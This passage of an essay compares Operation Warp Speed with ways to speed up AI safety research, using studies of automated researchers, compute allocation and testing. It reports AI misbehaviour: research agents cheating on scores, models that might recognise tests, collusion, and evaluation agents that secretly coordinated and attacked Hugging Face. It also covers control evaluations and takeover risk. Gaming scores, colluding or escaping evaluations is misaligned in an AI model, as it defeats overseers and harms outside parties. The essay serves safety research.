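The successful projects mostly applied existing knowledge. During the Second World War an American commission produced a licensed flu vaccine in under two years, building on research from the 1930s. Similar crash programmes against anthrax failed because scientists understood the disease less well. In 2020 Art Levinson, a former head of the biotechnology company Genentech, told Azar that he had no "discovery issue", only problems of execution and manufacturing. D'Souza and colleagues doubt that enough is known about Alzheimer's disease for a programme like Warp Speed. More basic research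 may have to come first, and it often works better in sequence than in parallel.

The vaccine programme also had a clear test of success, the efficacy threshold that the FDA published before the large trials began. Researchers testing treatments had patients at different stages of illness and often had no control group. The F-35 had to meet many requirements at once, and its designers were still changing it during production.

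Finally, if a vaccine failed its trial, the company could stop making it and the government could throw away the doses already in storage. The government paid about $20 for a dose of Pfizer's. Each F-35 cost about $116 million, on GAO's 2006 figures. No air force would scrap hundreds of aircraft at that price, so every fault that testing found after production had to be repaired at extra cost.

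## Ways to buy speed in AI safety research

AI safety researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, and to detect when the systems do not. Much of the work concerns future systems that are more capable than people and whose actions people may be unable to judge on their own.

All five of Warp Speed's methods have a counterpart in AI safety research. A safety technique that fails can also be discarded at little cost, like a spoiled vaccine dose and unlike a fighter jet. But every vaccine company had to pass a Phase 3 trial with a published threshold, and most safety techniques face no comparable test. Anyone who pays for speed in AI safety therefore has to decide in advance what result would count as success.

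### Several research agendas at once

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training AI systems on people's judgements of their answers. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*, his introduction to a November interview, that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. This is Patel's wording, and he gives no odds for particular approaches. If it is right, funding only the favourite would have at best an even chance of success. Funding three approaches with, for example, a 40% chance each would give a 78% chance of at least one success if they failed independently.

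Funding several agendas raises the chance that one of them is ready in time, but the funder risks money and years of researchers' work on the ones that fail. Every agenda should have to pass an equally demanding test, because a funder with many candidates and a loose test will always find one that passes.

How much safety this buys depends on whether the approaches would fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them:

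- the technique costs so much, in money or performance, that companies will not use it;
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- models learn early in training to pretend to share people's goals;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly;
- checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it;
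- models carry over what they learned in safety training to new situations in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
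| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a new model learns from the combined result | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

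The first three techniques are the cheapest and the easiest to add to current models, but the five conditions that might defeat RLHF might also defeat the other two. Backing all three would therefore give a funder very little protection against one of them failing. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, since dangerous carry-over from safety training is the only condition that clearly threatens both. That condition threatens every technique except Scientist AI, much as all six of Warp Speed's vaccines would have failed if the spike protein had been the wrong target.

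Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiments. Counting the conditions also treats them all as equally likely. In one case, their table marks a technique, iterated amplification, as not prone to deception or collusion, although they write that it may be prone to both.

Companies are unlikely to correct the imbalance themselves. Scientist AI and iterated amplification would probably produce less capable systems, so a company that adopted either could fall behind its rivals. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly financed projects are better placed to pursue these approaches. The problem resembles the earlier finding that rivals in a research race choose projects that are too similar.

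Britain has already funded one unusual agenda through its research agency ARIA, which runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, was a leading advocate of formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. He announced his departure in April 2026. *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, covers his departure and his move to a very different approach. His change of mind suggests that expert rankings of these agendas are as unstable as the Manhattan Project's rankings of its routes to a bomb, though one person's change of mind does not show that formal verification will fail.

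### Experiments run by AI agents

A funder can also speed up a single agenda by running many experiments at the same time. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study in which AI agents ran the experiments. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave the agents ten kinds of failure to reduce, including deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

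For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a training method and wrote a description of it. A separate AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. The agent then trained a small, openly available model for about 30 minutes on one chip and submitted it to a separate program that scored it.

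The score measured how much of the gap to perfect performance the method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that started at 0.40 and reached 0.85 would have closed 0.45/0.60, or 75%, of the gap. Each agent tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), so a method scored zero if it brought no improvement on at least one benchmark.

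For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement persisted. The methods also helped in almost all the simulated conversations, in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. When agents worked on a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not carry over.

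Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because public benchmarks already measured them and human researchers' time limited progress. They also considered these problems safer to automate, because an objective score shows whether a method works. An automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed where people have to judge the answer, as in research on supervising an AI more capable than its supervisors.

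The study compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the humans closed 20%.

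Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. Only the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores. Their result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it was partly due to luck. The study is better evidence that agents can search cheaply than that they have better ideas. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960, not counting the chips. A single eight-hour human proposal cost $1,200 at $150 an hour.

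The parallel agents explored less widely than one would expect from their number. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, and for power seeking 95% did. Sharing results probably helped them. The score for sycophancy was 23.3% when the agents could read one another's findings and 17.1% when they could not, though each figure comes from a single run.

The test for side effects was also weak. All ten reported methods made models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The test could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, so all ten passed.

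In a further experiment, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training. The agents had used the same audit to choose their data, so it was not an independent test of the model.

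An earlier Anthropic experiment shows why independent tests matter. Anthropic had nine agents look for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. A score of 1 meant the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. According to The Decoder, the best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks but only 0.47 on new coding tasks, and the gains did not carry over to Anthropic's production models.

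Running agents in parallel allows many more attempts per week. The money at risk is small, but every extra attempt is another chance for a useless method to score well by luck. Someone therefore has to choose a held-out test before the search begins and keep it out of the agents' reach.

### Compute secured in advance

A safety team can lose months if it waits for a technique to look promising before asking for the computing power, test environments and staff to evaluate it. Securing these early is like building a vaccine factory during the trials. The money may be wasted if the technique fails, but the technique still has to pass the same evaluation before anyone relies on it.

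Computing power, or compute, is a safer purchase than a factory in one respect, because a company can give unused chips to another project. This also makes it easy for a company to take back compute it has promised to a safety team.

OpenAI made such a promise in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned.

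Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Most of the sources said the shortage grew worse after the failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but one said it had been there from the start. The team published experiments that December on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but according to one source, the shortage prevented more ambitious work.

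The promise was also too vague to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. It covered only compute "secured to date" in July 2023, so its share of the total would have shrunk as OpenAI bought more chips. If the company's compute had doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 stock would have been 10% of the total after one year and about 1% after four.

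Pfizer's contract with the government stated a quantity, a price and a condition for payment, so each side could hold the other to it. A usable compute pledge would likewise state how many chip-hours an AI company's safety team receives each quarter and let someone outside the company check the delivery.

### Who should give up the compute

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its compute among research on more capable AI, safety research and paying customers. In the model, a regulator wants to minimise the risk that people permanently lose control of AI, while limiting how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities are delayed.

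In the starting scenario, capability research gets 50% of compute, customers get 45% and safety gets 5%. The company takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms top human experts. Gan assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe over that period, a figure he took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He says his results are not estimates of the real risk.

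The danger at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ] e^(−S).

F is the level of capability and Ḟ is how fast it is rising. The first term, h(F), is the danger of each month spent at that level, and the second is the danger of each step up. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces every later danger by the same proportion. H is the sum of λ over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to H = 1.39.

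Early spending helps because a discovery reduces only the danger that comes after it. Suppose a discovery halves all later danger. If researchers make it at the start, H falls to 0.69 and the probability of catastrophe to 50%. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of capability development. If researchers make the discovery at the halfway point, it halves only that portion. H then falls to 0.87 and the probability to 58%.

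Early safety research also takes less service away from customers, because the company has fewer chips then and its models are less useful. All the plans below take the extra compute from customers. The last three each take away the same amount of service, equal to about two months at the average level.

| Plan | Share of compute for safety | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scenario | 5% throughout | 75% |
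| Constant increase | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% by the halfway point | 51.0% |

If the starting risk is 25% instead, the twelve-stage plan reduces it to about 14%.

The company could instead take the compute from capability research. That gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, so each unit moved reduces the danger by 25% more than a unit taken from customers. But it also delays better models and the date when the company can give its research chips to customers. Under Gan's main assumptions, customers are the better source of compute if they would end up with more than 63.5% of it once the research is finished. If their share would be lower, some should come from capability research too.

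The answer also depends on how much compute research already uses, because a company that devotes much of its compute to research loses little time by giving some up. Gan finds that capability research becomes the better source whenever it starts with more than about 64% of compute. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went to something other than paying customers. This suggests that capability research is the better source, but the 73% includes free users and internal work, so research's share could be below 64%.

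Gan also calculates what a regulator would lose by fixing the shares before knowing how well safety research works. In ten of his 13 sets of assumptions, safety research does not also make AI more capable, and the best fixed plan comes within 0.28 percentage points of the best choice with full knowledge. In the other three, where it does, the gap could be nearly six points. Uncertainty about which techniques will work is therefore a poor reason to delay the spending, at least in this model.

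The model is most useful for comparing plans, but it simplifies a lot. It has one company, no rival that reacts, and a regulator who can see every use of compute and enforce the rules on it. Gan also set the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Above all, safety knowledge in the model accumulates steadily and never turns out to be false. Real research produces some wrong results, so early spending reduces danger only if somebody checks the findings.

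Actual spending seems close to Gan's starting scenario. He cites figures showing that safety received about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026. If research used about 70% of the company's compute, safety received roughly 4% of the total. He also notes that in 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others proposed spending at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

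### Tests written before the results

Evaluators can build the test for a safety technique while its developers are still working on it, just as vaccine companies ran animal studies alongside human trials. This saves developers months of waiting for a test, but the work is wasted if the technique changes so much that the test no longer suits it. Evaluators should set the passing score and the number of attempts before anyone sees a result, and developers should not see the test questions.

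Some of these tests resemble the human challenge trials that scientists proposed for COVID-19. Researchers deliberately build a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, and then see whether a safety technique can find or remove it. Open Philanthropy's call for proposals in technical AI safety, *TAIS RFP* (2025), makes the same comparison. The usual ethical objection to challenge trials hardly applies when the infected subject is a computer program, but the scientific objection still does, because a technique that catches an artificial fault may miss one that arises naturally.

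In another kind of test, called a control evaluation, a red team controls an AI and tries to use it for sabotage without being caught. A blue team tries to get useful work out of the same AI while blocking the sabotage. Both teams can write their rules and tasks before a new monitoring technique is ready.

Chen and colleagues used several such safeguards. Each agent had to describe its method, without results, before training began. The system then locked the description so the agent could not make up a better explanation after seeing the score. The scoring program was separate from the agents. Any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified, however well it did on safety.

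Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents still cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had trained the same method again in the hope of a luckier score. Repeated looks at a vaccine trial create a similar problem. Suppose that 150 methods are equally good, and each would get half of all possible questions right. On a test of 200 questions, chance alone typically moves a score by about 3.5 percentage points. If the luck is independent each time, the best of the 150 will score about 59% on average.

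The vaccine trials needed stricter thresholds at each interim analysis, but a safety researcher can instead test the winning method once on new questions. Chen and colleagues partly did this. They used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then used the simulated conversations, which had played no part in the choice, as the final test.

A stopping rule also saves money. Pfizer planned to stop its vaccine trial if the chance of success fell too low. A funder could apply the same rule to tests of a safety technique and move the remaining compute to the next candidate. The automated researchers stopped after 48 hours or when their scores levelled off. Using scores to decide when to stop does little harm as long as the final test is separate from those scores.

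### Paying only for results

A government or charity could use pull funding by promising a prize for a safety result. This could attract teams that the funder has never heard of. But if success is unlikely, the prize would have to be many times the cost of the work, and small research groups might not be able to wait for the money.

A prize needs a result that an outsider can check. Open Philanthropy's call for proposals offered grants, but some of its criteria are precise enough to adapt for a prize.

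| Result | Test that a buyer could set |
|---|---|
| Making a model forget dangerous information | A red team with full access to the model, but not to the information, cannot recover it |
| Detecting backdoors | The technique flags the triggering inputs as they arrive, in models that an outside team has built |
| Controlling an untrustworthy AI | The AI completes useful tasks while a red team tries and fails to use it for sabotage |
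| Preventing one specific harm | Nobody can get the model to give competent help with building a bomb |

The first would be a demanding target. Open Philanthropy says that existing methods "utterly fail" to remove the information. All four tests show only that certain attackers failed in the time they had, so a buyer could hold back part of the prize for a year and give it to anyone who defeats the technique in the meantime.

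Nobody could write an equally clear specification for a general solution to controlling superintelligence, because the systems do not exist and people might not be able to judge their behaviour. A prize for high scores on existing benchmarks would be easy to specify, but a team might win it without making a model safer, as the agents' cheating shows. Funders can use prizes for the narrow problems in the table and grants for research whose result nobody can yet describe.

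### Grants and proposals for a state-led project

Most of the money in these examples is push funding. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) listed 21 research areas in its 2025 call for proposals and marked the ones it most wanted to support, including control evaluations, backdoors, and new ways to stop models from breaking their developers' rules. It also warned applicants that it would set a high bar in certain areas. A funder that publishes such a list can spread its grants across different approaches, as Warp Speed reserved places for different vaccine platforms. The list alone does not show how varied the funded projects were.

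The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposes a much larger effort, a government project costing several billion dollars. The project would compel the leading AI companies to share their plans in confidence and work together on safety. It would build secure government data centres, cut off from outside networks, where companies would have to train and test their riskiest models. Academic researchers would get access to large models, and the government would be able to train its own. The project could award money through competitions as well as grants, though the proposal does not specify what a winner would have to achieve.

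Several of these steps would save time. Outside researchers could start work on large models without first raising money for chips, and secure test sites would be ready before anyone needed them. But the project would also train models far more powerful than private companies could justify at the time, so that researchers could study dangerous behaviour early. This might bring forward the danger it was meant to reveal. The proposal accepts that risk on the grounds that it is better to discover the danger under controlled conditions. In Gan's terms, training these models is safety research that also advances capability, the case in which committing in advance carried the largest penalty.

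The 2023 budget may also no longer buy a lead over private companies. The proposal estimated that training GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, cost at most $200 million. According to Gan, Anthropic's spending on compute alone doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Several billion dollars might now achieve more if spent on evaluators, secure test sites and the expensive techniques that companies avoid.

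Warp Speed paid for vaccines, but the FDA still decided whether to authorize them. The Foundation for American Innovation has proposed a single project that would write the national safety rules, own the data centres and oversee the training of the most dangerous models. That project would need a separate body with the power to reject its results, but the proposal does not include one.

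## What would stay slow in AI safety research

A safety project would have to wait for some things even if it had several billion dollars and an independent body to judge its results. Vaccine companies could not speed up an immune response, and AI safety research may have fixed waits of its own. These waits are harder to identify, partly because AI is changing how long research takes.

### Insights that build on one another

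In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is limited more by time than by the number of researchers. In his invented example, aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that people can do in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four projects that take 25 years each, however many people join.

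If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time for projects that need 25 years. Suppose some research completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work but also brings AGI two years closer. This research seems to help safety far more than capabilities, but it leaves only 24 years, which is too short for those projects. Soares was answering researchers who justify making AI more capable by saying their work helps alignment even more.

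Soares expects that many people can study existing models' behaviour at once, since they can make observations in parallel, but he thinks theoretical work is hard to divide among them. He doubts anyone could have found general relativity without spending years rebuilding the underlying concepts. He also argues that fields tend to grow up around slightly mistaken ideas until a new generation knows enough to replace them. If alignment needs three such rounds, a five-year rush will fail however many people take part.

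One reader of the post objected that engineering often speeds up under pressure, as it has in wartime. Another replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what doing it would involve. Warp Speed's history fits both views. The work on mRNA and the spike protein took decades, much of it step by step, and parallel spending sped up vaccine development once that work was done.

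AIs doing research might complete each step faster. Running 10,000 copies of an AI at human speed for a year provides 10,000 years of labour, but only one year of consecutive thought. If each copy thinks 100 times faster than a person, that year allows a century of consecutive thought. The blogger Scott Alexander has framed the difficulty of alignment this way, asking how much progress "10,000 copies of GPT-6 working for a subjective century" could make on it.

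Recent mathematics gives some support to the optimists. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) contrasts the chatbots of 2024 with the AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. That conjecture about prime numbers had been open since 1859, and Soares uses mathematics as an example of a field where deep ideas arrive slowly. But mathematicians had stated the conjecture exactly and could check a proof. Alignment researchers have not agreed on how to state their problem, and Soares thinks finding the right concepts takes the most time.

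Faster thinking also doesn't shorten the wait for experiments. Suppose a step takes four weeks of thought and one week of training a model to test the idea. An AI that thinks 100 times faster finishes the step in just over a week, so the research goes about five times faster, not 100. This is Amdahl's law again, with the training run as the fixed part.

The same AI would also speed up work on capabilities. If everything in Soares's example happened five times faster, the 25-year projects would take five years, but AGI would arrive in 5.2 years, and the spare year would shrink to about ten weeks. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly argues that automated research helps a great deal, but that the amount of time the AIs have to do it still matters.

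### Spending a lead at the last moment

Some research cannot be done until the model it studies exists. In the autumn of 2026, people concerned with AI safety argued over a plan designed around this constraint. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) presents it as the fallback if governments cannot agree on a worldwide pause. Under this plan, companies that take alignment seriously try to stay ahead of those that do not. When their models are on the brink of superintelligence, they pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts, perhaps two months or six. They "burn the lead" on alignment research, then release their AI just before a less careful rival catches up.

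Alexander opposes "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA), the policy that a careful company should stop now even if nobody else does. He prefers to save the pause for the end because researchers could then use very advanced AIs in their alignment work. He calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race continues.

Research done early may study the wrong kind of system. A comment on Soares's post gives an example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers could not make sense of the features that small networks learned from images of handwritten digits, but they could mostly interpret those of larger networks trained on photographs. More years with the small networks would probably have taught them little. Before 2020, alignment researchers also had no general-purpose AI to study, and much of their theory has little bearing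 on today's language models.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current models as fairly well aligned but expresses serious worry about future ones. Good behaviour today is therefore limited evidence about systems that people can no longer supervise. According to a summary of an interview by Tom Reed, experiments can approximate superintelligence only "from below".

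The experimental evidence is mixed. Methods found by Anthropic's automated researchers still worked on somewhat larger models, but the gains from an earlier Anthropic experiment did not carry over to the company's production models. Both tests covered a much smaller jump than the one to superintelligence.

How often early work carries over affects when a company should do it. In Gan's model of compute, early spending does better partly because safety knowledge never loses its value. In his starting scenario, a discovery that halves all later danger leaves the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it comes at the start and 58% if it comes halfway through. If the early discovery stops working at the halfway point, the probability is 70%. The early discovery therefore needs more than about a 61% chance of carrying over to be a better bet than a late one that is sure to work.

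A company may also have hardly any lead to use. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic is on course for a lead of less than a month. If each research step takes just over a week, a month allows four steps in sequence and six months allows about 25. More chips would let the company try more ideas at each step, but would not add many steps.

The plan may shorten the lead. *Contra Scott on SURA* objects that the plan amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalist race, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good side speed up to stay ahead. If rival companies all reason this way, each speeds up in response to the others. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that many of the good outcomes depend on carrying out the fallback well, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He is unsure whether alignment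 is feasible under those conditions.

Companies could instead take some of the time earlier. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one company stop capability research on its own terms and move the staff to alignment and product work. It would resume training if its pause did not lead others to pause. The company would risk part of its lead but gain research time before the final weeks, and it might persuade rivals to join.

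Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work, and at 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. These are personal estimates, and the two scenarios differ in political will as well as time, so the extra time alone does not explain the gap.

### Checking the results

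With cheap AI researchers, the slow step would be judging results rather than producing them. Suppose agents report 1,000 findings, of which 100 are right, and a quick check passes 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 95 right findings and 90 wrong ones pass, so almost half of those that pass are wrong. Ten times as many agents would produce ten times as many wrong findings that pass. If an expert needs two days to check a finding thoroughly, checking the 185 that passed would take 370 days of expert work.

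A funder can shorten that queue by hiring more experts or using AI to check the work. AI checkers help more when they miss different errors. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but they may miss the same 10% if both are copies of the model that did the research.

Checking is quick when an outside test settles the answer. A program can score a benchmark in minutes or verify a formal proof. But as a reply to one of Soares's critics points out, a proof can't settle whether a system is aligned. A proof covers a mathematical description of the system, and someone still has to judge whether that description fits the actual system.

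Errors are harder to catch in work such as an argument that a model is not hiding its goals. No score reveals the mistake, and a reviewer who shares the author's mistaken assumption will find the argument sound. Paying for more reviewers adds little if they share that assumption too.

Even measuring what a model can do is taking longer. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that models were quickly gaining the skills needed for AI research and that those skills were becoming harder for evaluators to measure. METR tracks a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

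To find out how long a task takes a person, an evaluator normally has to pay someone to do it. If three people each attempt 100 tasks, one-hour tasks require 300 hours of work and 27-hour tasks require 8,100. At the current pace, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, to 270 hours, and one person would need almost seven working weeks to do a single task. Hiring more people would let the evaluator time more tasks at once, but each task would still take that long.

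METR also found models improving at work that is hard to score. Much safety research is hard to score, so this is good news for automating it, but people are less able to tell how good the resulting research is. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* predicts that using weaker AIs to align stronger ones will, by default, leave the developers in "a fairly ambiguous situation". They would have to either deploy an AI that might be dangerous or hold it back when it might be safe.

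### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Suppose a company tests a model 10,000 times and it never does anything dangerous. By the rule of three, which gave the limits on vaccine side effects, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If people use the model a million times a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day.

| Clean test runs | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures at a million uses a day |
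|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 300 a day |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 30 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 a day |
| 1.1 billion | 1 in 365 million | 1 a year |

Money helps here more than it did with vaccines, because a company does not have to recruit a volunteer for every test. Three million short conversations at ten cents each would cost $300,000. But three million tasks in which an AI works alone for hours would cost $150 million at $50 each, and somebody would have to detect any failures. The company would also have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model, while a vaccine stays the same after its trial.

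These limits hold only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind the testers never thought of, and the model fails on 1% of those. That would cause 100 failures a day, and no number of runs on the original tests would reveal them. Some users also search for requests that make a model misbehave. A model that can recognise a test might behave well in all 10,000 runs and differently afterwards.

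The runs must also be independent. If the 10,000 runs consist of 100 prompts repeated 100 times, they contain less information than 10,000 different prompts. Statisticians estimate the effective number of runs as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of runs, m is the number of repeats per prompt and ρ measures how alike the results for one prompt are. When ρ is 0.1, the 10,000 runs are worth only about 920, and the limit rises to roughly 3,300 failures a day. When ρ is 1, so that a prompt either always causes a failure or never does, they are worth 100 runs and the limit is about 30,000 a day.

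AI agents can also influence one another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. An evaluator who treated the 1,200 runs as independent would have badly misjudged the evidence, because one agent's behaviour could spread to hundreds of others.

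Repeating a prompt is still useful, because a model may answer it correctly once and wrongly the next time. Suppose two models each answer 97% of a set of questions correctly on a single try. One always fails on the same 3%, while the other has a 3% chance of error on every question at every try. If a model has to answer a question correctly five times in a row to get credit for it, the first scores 97% and the second about 86%.

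Testing each question only once cannot distinguish these two models. A company can find the questions the first model fails and avoid using it for them. But the second model may fail on any question, including one it has just answered correctly, so one correct answer is weak evidence that it will succeed the next time.

### Learning after release

A company can learn about rare failures by releasing a model in stages. If it first allows 1% of the expected use, or 10,000 uses a day, it will see 300,000 real uses in a month. If none of them fail, the upper limit on the failure rate falls to 1 in 100,000, which would be ten failures a day at full scale. These uses resemble later use more closely than any test does, though early customers may be unusually skilled or careful, and the company can count only the failures that somebody notices.

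At full scale, the company would collect the same 300,000 uses in just over seven hours. But people need time to notice a failure, report it and find its cause. A faster release exposes more users in the meantime, as happened with Johnson & Johnson's vaccine before the pause.

Incident reports can also reveal a kind of failure that no test was designed to detect. *AI 183 Pre Post Mortem* describes how, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published its own account and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research provided partial outside analysis. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. Other developers can now check whether their agents share such information, even if none of those agents has yet caused harm.

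The attack came from agents in an internal evaluation, so a staged public release would not have prevented it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI sets out controls that start earlier, requiring a model to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. The company also requires safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its next use. OpenAI adopted these rules itself, whereas a vaccine company could not waive the FDA's decision.

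Reviews of this kind take time, but they let a developer stop while few people or systems depend on the model. The developer can safely leave more questions to the next stage if it could undo the harm. Officials could accept some uncertainty about rare vaccine side effects because stopping the injections also stopped new cases of them. Similarly, if a chatbot gives wrong tax advice, the company can withdraw it and compensate the customers. But a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, cannot recall the copies. A company also could not count on stopping an AI that had copied itself to computers outside the company's control.

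Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance per use of causing an irreversible catastrophe. At a million uses a day, the chance of at least one within a year is about 31%. The company would need three billion independent, realistic test runs without a failure to rule out a higher rate, and it would learn from the first failure after release too late for the lesson to be useful. For harms like this, a review has to consider safeguards as well as a record of good behaviour, including limits on what the model can do. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access, which reduces the danger even if nobody knows how often a model would misuse the connection.
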